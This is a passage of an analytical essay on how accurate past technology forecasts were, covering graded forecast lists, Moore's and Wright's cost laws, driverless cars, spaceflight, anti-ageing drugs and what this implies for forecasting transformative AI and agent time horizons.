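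That trial would support the capability forecast. Hinton's later version, in which radiologists stop reading scans, would also require regulators and insurers to accept reports that no doctor had signed, and hospitals to use them for most scans. His advice would begin to look sensible only if radiologists' total workload then fell and vacancies disappeared. If radiologists are still reading most scans in 2031, his revised timing will have been wrong too.

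## Larger samples of forecasts and the statistics of technology trends

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is famous partly because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters usually are. To get a more representative sample, several researchers have graded every item in old lists of forecasts.

### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright of Bell Labs asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list.

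Each expert gave every forecast a mark from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". A 4 or 5 meant the forecast was wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% met this standard.

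Albright's rule mixes up how impressive a forecast was with whether it came true. If six experts gave a 2 and two gave a 3, the forecast would fail with an average of 2.25, although three-quarters of the experts thought it had come true. If four gave a 1 and four gave a 3, it would pass, although only half thought it had come true. The total is probably still about right. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list on his own and judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

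About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, a far higher share than in any of the other eight fields. The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers among the best, and those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extend. Other fields had trends too, but the one in computing was useful because it continued. The economist John Kay points out in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who projected the progress of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and underestimated only electronics.

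The computing forecasts may also have been easier, because businesses were already using computers in 1967, whereas nobody had ever put a person into hibernation. Muehlhauser notes that no one asked other experts at the time how likely the 100 innovations were, so there is no baseline for judging the 45%.

Kahn and Wiener were certainly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. They described the innovations on a second, "less likely" list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%. If they gave each of those exactly 83% and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

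### Military forecasts for 2020

For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. One source was a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts and could give partial credit. At least four of them graded each forecast.

The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how one counts half-right forecasts. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

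Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. They chose this generous rule because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, but it means that they scored every statement as a capability forecast. They also made the grading stricter by removing the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available if research went well, the graders saw only that it would be available.

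In both this exercise and Albright's, forecasters faced no penalty for failing to mention technologies that did appear. Someone who made only safe predictions and missed the most important invention of the period could get a perfect score.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the distant future when they haven't been chosen for their accuracy. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts.

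Arb's researchers searched 475 files containing about a third of the writers' non-fiction. They ignored the fiction, picked out predictions and graded each as right, wrong, or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no target date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

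The table gives the results from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column is a recalculation that counts every ambiguous prediction as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
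| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on a phone's screen, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, while Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right.

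### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky concludes that the record is "fine". People often combine two charges, that past forecasters were overconfident and that they couldn't say anything useful, but he accepts only the first. He thinks being right 40–50% of the time about non-obvious developments decades away is enough to make such forecasts worth considering.

Dan Luu thinks forecasters' record is poor. Luu took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but several had made predictions too vague, too few or too far in the future to grade properly. Of the three who could be graded on more than a handful of claims, Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%.

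Some of this disagreement comes from grading rules. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, while Karnofsky leaves near misses out. Luu also rejects some predictions that Arb marked as right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, and another said only that something "may well" happen. Arb's graders made errors in both directions, and they paid readers to find them. They first accepted Heinlein's prediction that a giant radar network and an electronic brain would control all aircraft, then changed the grade to ambiguous after a reader objected.

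The effect of scoring rules is clearest when studies are compared. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Only 14% of the forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with Kott and Perconti's 76%. But Fye required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the time horizon. If someone predicted in 2000 that a device would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2010, Fye's rule would count the forecast as a failure and Kott and Perconti's would count it as a complete success.

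Grading doesn't explain everything. Luu agrees that the three novelists would still beat the futurists under stricter rules. The results also depend on whose predictions are graded. Kurzweil made unusually bold claims, while Karnofsky thinks many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be very exciting.

Luu claims that accurate forecasters know their field deeply, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. Luu's examples of accurate forecasters include Steve Yegge, a software engineer who got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft executives who foresaw in internal memos in the 1990s that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system, including Windows. But Luu picked these people from memory because they had been right, and most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead. Steve Ballmer,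 another Microsoft executive, also had excellent information, yet he said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share.

Other evidence on expertise is mixed. Kahn and Wiener were generalists, yet they predicted computing well. The economist Bryan Caplan says he has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against extravagant claims, which takes judgment more than specialist knowledge. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on AI but not overall. Deep knowledge probably helps, especially in noticing when a trend is about to end, as chip engineers did and Kurzweil didn't. Luu's sample is too small and too selective to show how much it helps.

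The overall percentages depend heavily on the rules, so the difference between 45% and 76% means little. The gap between fields is firmer evidence because within each study, Albright's and Kott and Perconti's, the same panel applied the same rules to information technology and everything else.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

If steady trends made computing predictable, forecasters can look for similar trends elsewhere. Jeffrey Funk recommends this in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, after finding that the magazine *Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthroughs from new science. Funk contrasts those picks with electronic components, many of which improved rapidly for decades.

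Economists apply Moore's law to more than computer chips. In their general version, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage r each year:

cost after t years = cost now × (1 − r)^t

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated the inflation-adjusted yearly rate for many products. The table gives five of these rates.

| Product | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for the cost to halve |
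|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 17 years |
| Electric cookers | 2% | 35 years |

Wright's law makes cost depend on experience instead of time. Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that aeroplanes got cheaper as factories built more of them. The resulting learning curve is the regular fall in a product's unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production:

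cost = a · x^(−w)

Here x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how fast the makers learn. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). A common rule of thumb is that the cost falls 20% with each doubling, so 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is about 0.32.

If each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20% and the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. After ten doublings, or 1,024 units, the cost is $107. After twenty, or about a million units, it is $12. The first doubling takes one extra unit and the twentieth takes about half a million, so the cost keeps falling quickly only if production keeps growing. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

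The two laws give the same answer when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes:

cost = constant × e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law again, with cost falling by a steady percentage each year. For example, if cumulative production rises 40% a year and cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, cost falls about 10% a year.

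### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They fitted each formula to the data available up to an earlier year, then compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, because its extra flexibility let it fit random variation in the data.

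Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every product, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart and explains why they nearly tied.

The test gave Wright's law an advantage because it used the amounts that companies later produced, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also treated later production as known when they tested the law on 51 products. They warn that if a product gets cheaper for a reason unrelated to production and people then buy more of it, the data will show a learning curve even if the makers learned nothing from production. A government that subsidises production to bring costs down is relying on makers to learn from producing more.

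### Error bars for a trend

A forecast that solar modules will cost a certain amount in 2030 is of limited use unless it includes a range. Farmer and Lafond calculated one by treating progress as a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks add up. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the simplest version gives:

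variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term grows because shocks accumulate over time. The second reflects uncertainty about the trend, since an error in the estimated yearly fall repeats every year. More past data shrinks the second term but not the first.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on historical data by making 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to affect the next. After they allowed for this, the predicted ranges of error matched the actual errors well. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

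In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a median of about 15 cents in 2013 dollars. Uncertainty compounds over those 17 years, so the forecast is imprecise even though the trend is well tested. With the allowance for linked shocks, there is about a two-in-three chance that the price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5% chance that it will be higher than in 2013.

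These results apply to technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear fall in cost, including crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster who applies a learning curve to a new product can't know in advance whether its cost will clearly fall.

### Solar power and official forecasts

Official forecasters were too pessimistic about solar power for years. In 2010 the International Energy Agency's main scenario put world solar capacity at about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world reached that figure around the start of 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency's later scenarios also underestimated solar growth. It describes its scenarios as explorations of policy rather than forecasts, but governments and companies used them for planning.

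Under Wright's law, an error in forecasting production leads to an error in forecasting cost. Lafond and colleagues estimate that solar modules get 23% cheaper with each doubling. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010, so growth to the 180 in the IEA's scenario would be just over two doublings and would cut the cost by 43%. The actual growth to 2,000 is between five and six doublings, which would cut it by 77%. A forecaster who used the right learning curve with the IEA's scenario would therefore have expected modules to cost about two and a half times too much. Forecasters who expect expensive modules will also expect few people to buy them, which reinforces the error in forecasting production.

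Forecasters made the opposite error about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### Small units and large projects

The contrast between solar and nuclear power suggests that small standard products improve faster than large custom projects. One large reactor supplies about a gigawatt. Matching it takes 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels, or about 21 doublings from the first panel. By the time they have produced that first gigawatt, panel makers have done most of their early, expensive learning on cheap units, while reactor builders have completed only one unit.

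Panel makers also get results sooner than reactor builders. They can change a process, test the next batch and throw it away if it fails. A reactor takes years to build, and its designers can't discard it and try again. If the next site has different ground, contractors or safety rules, some of what the builders learned will no longer apply. SpaceX had an advantage similar to that of panel makers because Falcon 9 flew so often.

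Farmer and Lafond's price histories fit this explanation. Solar modules have become more than 2,000 times cheaper since the 1950s, after inflation, while the cost of American nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled. But comparing two technologies can't isolate the effect of size, since nuclear plants also had to meet stricter safety rules.

The same data contain exceptions. Cookers are small, standard and made in large numbers, yet their cost fell by only 1–2% a year. Several plastics and industrial chemicals got cheaper about as fast as solar modules, even though they are made in enormous plants. Small units seem to make rapid learning possible, but there must also be room for improvement. A cooker needs a certain amount of metal and has to be big enough for a saucepan, whereas solar engineers could use thinner silicon, waste less of it and get more electricity from each panel.

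### What a cost trend leaves out

A cost trend predicts the price of a defined unit, which may not be what a buyer pays for. Solar modules are only part of a solar power system, and the cost of installing them has fallen more slowly than their price. A television today is also much better than one from 1970, so the fall in price per set understates progress.

Forecasters can predict a product's price accurately and still be wrong about what people will do when it gets cheaper. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones and broadband instead. Kay gives the example of fully automated grocery shops, which were technically feasible by 1998 but which customers didn't want. Virtual reality headsets became sharper and cheaper, but many owners still stopped using them.

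A cost trend also can't show when a product will first work. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than the cost of transistors, but drug companies couldn't use that trend to learn which molecules would help patients. Similarly, scaling laws for AI predict a model's error on text better than they predict what the model will be able to do. In 2012 an analyst could have drawn a cost curve for the laser sensors on Google's test cars, but not for driverless taxi rides, because no company had sold any yet.

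## Which explanations fit all the cases

A general explanation of why technology forecasts succeed or fail should fit the successes as well as the failures. People usually attribute a missed forecast to difficult hardware, cautious regulators or executives who exaggerated, and each of these explanations fits some of the famous failures.

The table scores seven cases on six features. One feature is the harm a product does on the rare occasions when it fails. Another is a scalable input, meaning something a company can buy more of to improve the product, such as data or computing power.

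| Case | Result against forecasts | Cost of a rare failure | New hardware | Regulation | Scalable input | Feedback | Existing demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Years late | High | Some | Varies by state | Yes | Slow for rare events | High |
| VR in mass use | Missed | Low | Much | Light | No | Fairly fast | Low |
| Reusable boosters | 17 months late, but well ahead of critics' expectations | Low | Much | Moderate | Partly | Fast | High |
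| People on Mars | Missed | High | Much | Moderate | No | Very slow | Low |
| Rapid life extension | Missed | High | Little | Heavy | No | Very slow | High |
| AI in mathematics and language | Early | Low | Little | Light | Yes | Fast | Not needed |
| Replacing radiologists | Missed | High | Little | Heavy | Yes | Mixed | High |

Demand is marked "not needed" for AI because those were capability forecasts, and a machine can prove a theorem that nobody wants to buy.

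### Hardware and scaling

The need for new hardware doesn't explain all the cases. Reusable boosters needed a lot of new equipment, yet they did far better than SpaceX's competitors had expected. The forecast about radiologists failed even though the software runs on ordinary computers. Needing new hardware probably does make a forecast less likely to come true, since forecasts about information technology did best in both of the large samples.

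Scaling explains AI's early successes better than anything else in the table, but driving also had growing data and computing power. Tesla trained its software on video from its customers' cars, and hospitals had millions of stored scans.

Self-driving cars may have been delayed partly because car companies couldn't make full use of scaling. A car's computer has to react within a fraction of a second and runs on the car's battery, so engineers couldn't make the model a thousand times larger, as language-model companies did. That doesn't explain the delay in radiology, because a hospital can send a scan to a data centre and wait a minute for the answer. More data and computing power improved the software in both fields, but companies also had to show that it was safe in rare cases.

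### Driverless cars in permissive and restrictive states

American states make their own rules for driverless cars, so comparing them is a rough test of whether regulation caused the delay. In June 2011 Nevada became the first state to authorise the cars. *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* (Calo, 2011) reports that the votes were 36–6 and 20–1. Calo knew of no law that had prohibited driverless cars before then.

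Nevada went further in 2017 with a law that let fully autonomous cars use the state's highways if they could detect a fault and stop safely. The law also barred local governments from adding their own fees or requirements (Stinnesbeck (2017), in *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*). Legislators wanted to attract the industry, but the public waited eight years for a ride in Las Vegas. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began offering free trips there between selected stops in September 2025 (Mathews (2025), in *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*).

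Regulation may have contributed to Zoox's delay, because its shuttles have no steering wheel and federal rules normally require one. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that the head of the federal safety regulator would "absolutely" consider dropping the requirement. But Waymo's cars have steering wheels, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo was still only starting driverless operation in Las Vegas in July 2026, at first for its own employees. Texas passed a permissive law in 2017, but members of the public couldn't freely hail a driverless car in Austin until 2025.

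Regulation can't explain why companies missed their target dates of 2020 and 2021. They had permission to operate in Texas, but none had a car that was ready. Texas alone has about 31 million people, enough customers for a much larger fleet than any company had by then.

Rules matter more now that self-driving cars work. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* counts 26 states that allowed full deployment in April 2026. Three months later, Waymo was serving the public in six states, all of them permissive according to IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026). If Waymo had chosen six of the 50 states at random, the chance that all six were among those 26 would have been about 1.4%.

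Comparing states can't fully separate the effect of the law from the effect of the weather. The cities Waymo served in those six states get little snow, while New York, Massachusetts and Illinois, which don't allow driverless taxis, have hard winters. Pennsylvania and Michigan have permissive laws but also snow, and Waymo wasn't serving the public in either.

New York City provides more direct evidence. Waymo's permits to test eight cars there with safety drivers expired on 31 March 2026, and state rules still require a person behind the wheel (Vital City, *Where's Waymo?*). In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) blames opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions.

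Other states have seen similar opposition. *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that labour groups had blocked bills favourable to the industry in at least eight states by May. After a union representing 70,000 app drivers objected, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless taxis (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

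Chicago is a harder case. A bill for a pilot programme is stuck in an Illinois House committee, and one union estimates that each driverless car replaces about four jobs. But *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that human drivers are still mapping the streets in a new car model built for winter weather. Waymo might not be ready to open there even if the bill passed now.

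Nevada's law passed easily in 2011, partly because driverless cars didn't yet threaten anyone's job. Opposition grew as the service became available. Regulation therefore doesn't explain well why the first product was late, but it does explain well why national adoption, which Lyft's forecast required, has been slow.

Regulators can also respond to the technology's own failures. *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026) describes one such response, California's freeway ban. Treating that ban and the cars' rare mistakes as separate causes of delay would be double counting.

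### Rules for rockets and their passengers

Private spaceflight has had unusually light rules on passenger safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* explains that in 2004 Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most such rules for eight years, to give the new industry time to develop. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently until January 2028. The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone.

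Companies must tell customers that spaceflight is risky and that the government has not certified the spacecraft (Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*). Suborbital tourism has always operated under these rules, and Virgin Galactic still flew its first paying customers 16 years late. Lighter rules could hardly have prevented that delay, though stricter ones might have lengthened it.

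The ban covers only the safety of people on board. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* notes that the agency still licenses commercial launches, including those of Falcon 9. Licensing didn't stop SpaceX from launching 165 Falcon 9s in 2025. SpaceX has complained that waits for licences delayed some Starship test flights, but those delays lasted weeks or months, while its Mars schedule has slipped by years. SpaceX hasn't built a ship that can fly to Mars and land, so no regulator has held one back.

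### Drug regulators and ageing

Regulation is a more serious obstacle to treatments for ageing. The FDA approves drugs for particular uses and has never approved a drug for ageing itself. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), a summary of a meeting between researchers, companies and FDA staff, reports that no biological marker of ageing has been validated as a substitute for measuring health or survival. Stephen Kritchevsky, a researcher on ageing, said at the meeting that the trial results the FDA finds most attractive are also the slowest and most expensive to obtain.

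The agency has reason to be cautious. If ten million healthy people took a drug that seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them each year, it would harm 1,000 people a year. Sandra Kweder, a former FDA official, argued at the meeting that describing a drug as "well-tolerated" isn't enough when the people taking it aren't ill.

Yet the proposed metformin trial, known as TAME, had permission but lacked money. It would test whether the drug delays several diseases of ageing at once. FDA staff discussed the trial's design with its organisers in 2015, and by 2019 the agency had accepted it, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. James Peyer, who runs a company developing drugs for diseases of ageing, later complained to STAT that more than six years had passed since the FDA's "green light" and that the trial should have been almost finished. Its sponsor still lists donors among its needs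 (AFAR's *The TAME Trial*).

The trial's leader, Barzilai (2021), put the cost at about $50 million, which is what Meta's headset and glasses division loses in just over a day.

Rules still contribute to the shortage of money. A company can't sell a drug as a treatment for ageing without an approved indication, so it has to prove the drug works against one disease at a time. Eric Morgen, whose company develops such drugs, told the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting that this leaves most of a drug's potential value out of reach and discourages investment. An approved indication for ageing would probably bring in more money and trials.

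A change in drug regulation wouldn't have made Kurzweil's forecast for 2011 come true, because no company had a drug awaiting approval that could add a year of life expectancy every year. Companies can also start by testing a drug against a recognised disease, which is how the first trial of cell reprogramming won clearance in January 2026. This route is difficult too. Joan Mannick, a drug developer, described low-dose drugs related to rapamycin that had improved older people's response to flu vaccine and reduced respiratory infections. A later trial failed, partly because it counted symptoms that often had causes other than a confirmed infection.

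Headsets make regulation even less convincing as a general explanation. Companies could sell them to almost anyone without a regulator certifying their benefits, yet sales fell far short of the forecasts. Of the seven cases, regulation mattered most in radiology, where rules and insurance still keep a doctor involved even though software has become good at some kinds of reading. But regulation was not the only obstacle there, because most products could read only part of a scan.

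### What sellers gain from early dates

A company that announces an early date can attract investors, recruits and press coverage years before anyone can check whether the date was right. Researchers who study projects call a deliberately favourable estimate strategic misrepresentation. They distinguish it from the planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), planners who commit this fallacy sincerely imagine a project going well and overlook the many ways it could go wrong.

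The best evidence comes from large projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies them, has collected the results of more than 16,000, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that they come from 136 countries and go back to 1910. Just under half finished within budget, but only 8.5% also finished on time, according to Gardner (2023), in *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*. Fewer than 1% did both and delivered the promised benefits.

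Builders of dams and railways know that such things can be built, but a company developing the first driverless taxi has no finished example to copy, so its schedule is likely to be even less reliable than theirs.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) examined 2,062 public projects. Those with large cost overruns also tended to deliver far less benefit than planned, according to ENR's *Study*, which summarises the results. In suborbital tourism, too, flights came later, tickets cost more and fewer passengers flew than Futron had forecast.

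These figures don't show how much of the error is deliberate. When researchers ask forecasters why their estimates were wrong, the forecasters mention strategic misrepresentation, changes of plan and bad weather, but not optimism as a main cause. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports psychologists' reply that people can't see their own biases. If so, the forecasters' failure to name optimism isn't evidence either way. The private doubts Christiano heard from engineers suggest that some public dates for driverless cars were exaggerated. But GM and Ford spent billions of dollars on the technology, which suggests that their managers believed at least part of what they announced.

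Journalists make the public record look more optimistic than the forecasters were. Suppose 20 executives each predict a different year for a technology's arrival, from 2017 to 2036. A reporter who quotes the three boldest will print 2017, 2018 and 2019, although half the executives predict 2027 or later. Readers will remember the three early dates and conclude that the whole industry was wrong.

Sellers' incentives are probably not the main explanation, because people with nothing to sell often didn't do much better. Christiano was too optimistic about taxis even though he stood to lose money by being wrong. Most surveyed researchers and superforecasters expected AI to take much longer to excel at mathematics than it did, while Hassabis, whose company sells AI, was much closer. Discounting every seller's date would have worked well for cars but badly for mathematics.

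Incentives also can't explain why the same seller did better in one field than another. Musk had similar reasons to promise early dates for reusable boosters and for Mars. He was 17 months late with the boosters, and SpaceX's cargo will reach Mars at least six years late. It makes sense to assume that a seller's date is too early, but how much too early has to depend on the technology.

### The features that fit best

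Six of the seven cases fit the explanation that a prediction's success depended on how much harm a rare failure could do. Where one rare failure could kill someone or ruin a mission, companies missed their dates. SpaceX and AI companies could fail often and learn from it, because a crashed booster had already delivered its customer's satellite and a wrong proof harmed nobody. Headsets are the exception, because their failures did little harm and they still didn't sell.

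Feedback speed is a closely related explanation, because people can practise quickly when they lose little by making mistakes. Both successes had fast feedback, and none of the cases with slow feedback went well. But fast feedback wasn't enough for headset makers either, although they could test a new lens within weeks and count their sales every quarter.

A lack of existing demand explains why forecasts for headsets failed. Satellite operators were already buying launches when SpaceX began recovering boosters, whereas few people had a daily task that needed a headset. Demand can't make a technology work, as life extension shows, but a deployment forecast is unlikely to come true without it. Cheap failures and fast feedback therefore seem to matter for both capability and deployment forecasts, while existing demand matters mainly for deployment.

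All three features affect how fast a technology develops and spreads, but they don't determine whether a forecast about it is right. A forecaster who knows that rare failures have serious consequences can predict a later date. The executives got their dates for driverless cars wrong because the problem was hard and they hadn't allowed enough time for it.

### Seven cases can fit many stories

Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. If a coin toss decided whether each case had each of six features, there would be about a 32% chance that at least one feature matched the seven outcomes with no more than one exception. There would be about a 15% chance that some pair of features, taken together, matched all seven.

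The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because anyone filling in the table today already knows the outcomes. A scorer in 2012 might not have rated demand for VR as low, since Goldman's analysts didn't think it was low even in 2016. The cases also overlap, since two involve SpaceX, and they are in the table partly because they are famous. Changing a single score can also change which explanations fit. If a scorer decided that a booster crash was costly because SpaceX lost a valuable rocket, the explanation based on the cost of a rare failure would no longer fit one of the only two successes.

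New cases would be a better test if people scored them before knowing the results. Laundry-folding robots are a good candidate. Dropping a shirt does almost no harm and shops would pay for the work, but practice with real cloth is slow. Engineers might build a simulator that lets robots practise millions of folds a day and transfer the skill to real cloth. If the robots still can't match a shop employee ten years later, harmless mistakes and fast feedback matter less than they seem to.

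Trucks could also provide evidence against the explanation. The 2016 survey's median forecast for when machines could do a truck driver's job is 2027, and a heavy truck's rare failures are at least as dangerous as a taxi's. If a company automates the whole job by then, including the work at loading docks, the risk of serious failures doesn't always make forecasts too early. A crewed landing on Mars in the early 2030s would be stronger evidence, because Mars missions combine serious failures with slow feedback and almost no paying customers.

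## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

No single past case matches transformative AI. A machine that can do most paid work must be able to both fold laundry and prove theorems, and forecasts about those two abilities erred in opposite directions. The effect on the economy also depends on employers, customers and regulators, so forecasting it is more like forecasting driverless taxis or radiology than mathematics.

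Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI can count as transformative because of what it is capable of doing. His short definition requires an actual transition, which can't happen until people use the technology widely. Two forecasters who use different definitions can therefore give dates decades apart even if they agree about the technology.

Even forecasts that seem to separate capability from use may not do so. The survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. Much of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since the survey's organisers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, instead say that the later date also covers economic deployment.

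### Whether agents will improve as slowly as cars

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, writing code and running it. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that it would take about a decade to build agents a company would use in place of an employee or intern. He said that agents couldn't remember what someone had taught them and were poor at using a computer. He also expected the march of nines he had seen at Tesla, because a single mistake in important software can expose millions of people's personal data. He admitted that the ten-year figure came from intuition.

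Patel objected that self-driving engineers had spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which language models already have. He added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and that an office agent doesn't have to react within a fraction of a second. Karpathy largely accepted the points about cost and speed but doubted that language models had solved as much as Patel thought.

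In 2023, Christiano had already rejected the comparison with driving, where most minutes are easy and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and reread their code before anyone uses it. But he accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" is much larger than benchmark scores suggest.

Both are right about some kinds of work. A bad report drafted by an agent may cost its user only an hour, but patients may die if the agent introduces a fault into the software that sets drug doses. The earlier cases suggest that agents will take over work where mistakes do little harm much sooner than work where they can do serious harm, even if the same model does both.

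### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress with time horizons. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays specialists to do well-defined software tasks as fast as they can, and has each agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

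| Agents | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Best public models, early 2026 | About 12 hours | About 1.5 hours |
| Companies' best internal models, early 2026 | 16 hours or more | 3 to 4 hours |

The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the others come from a METR report that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises. The 12-hour figure could be anything from 5 to 61 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

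In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. It also reports that time horizons had doubled in four months.

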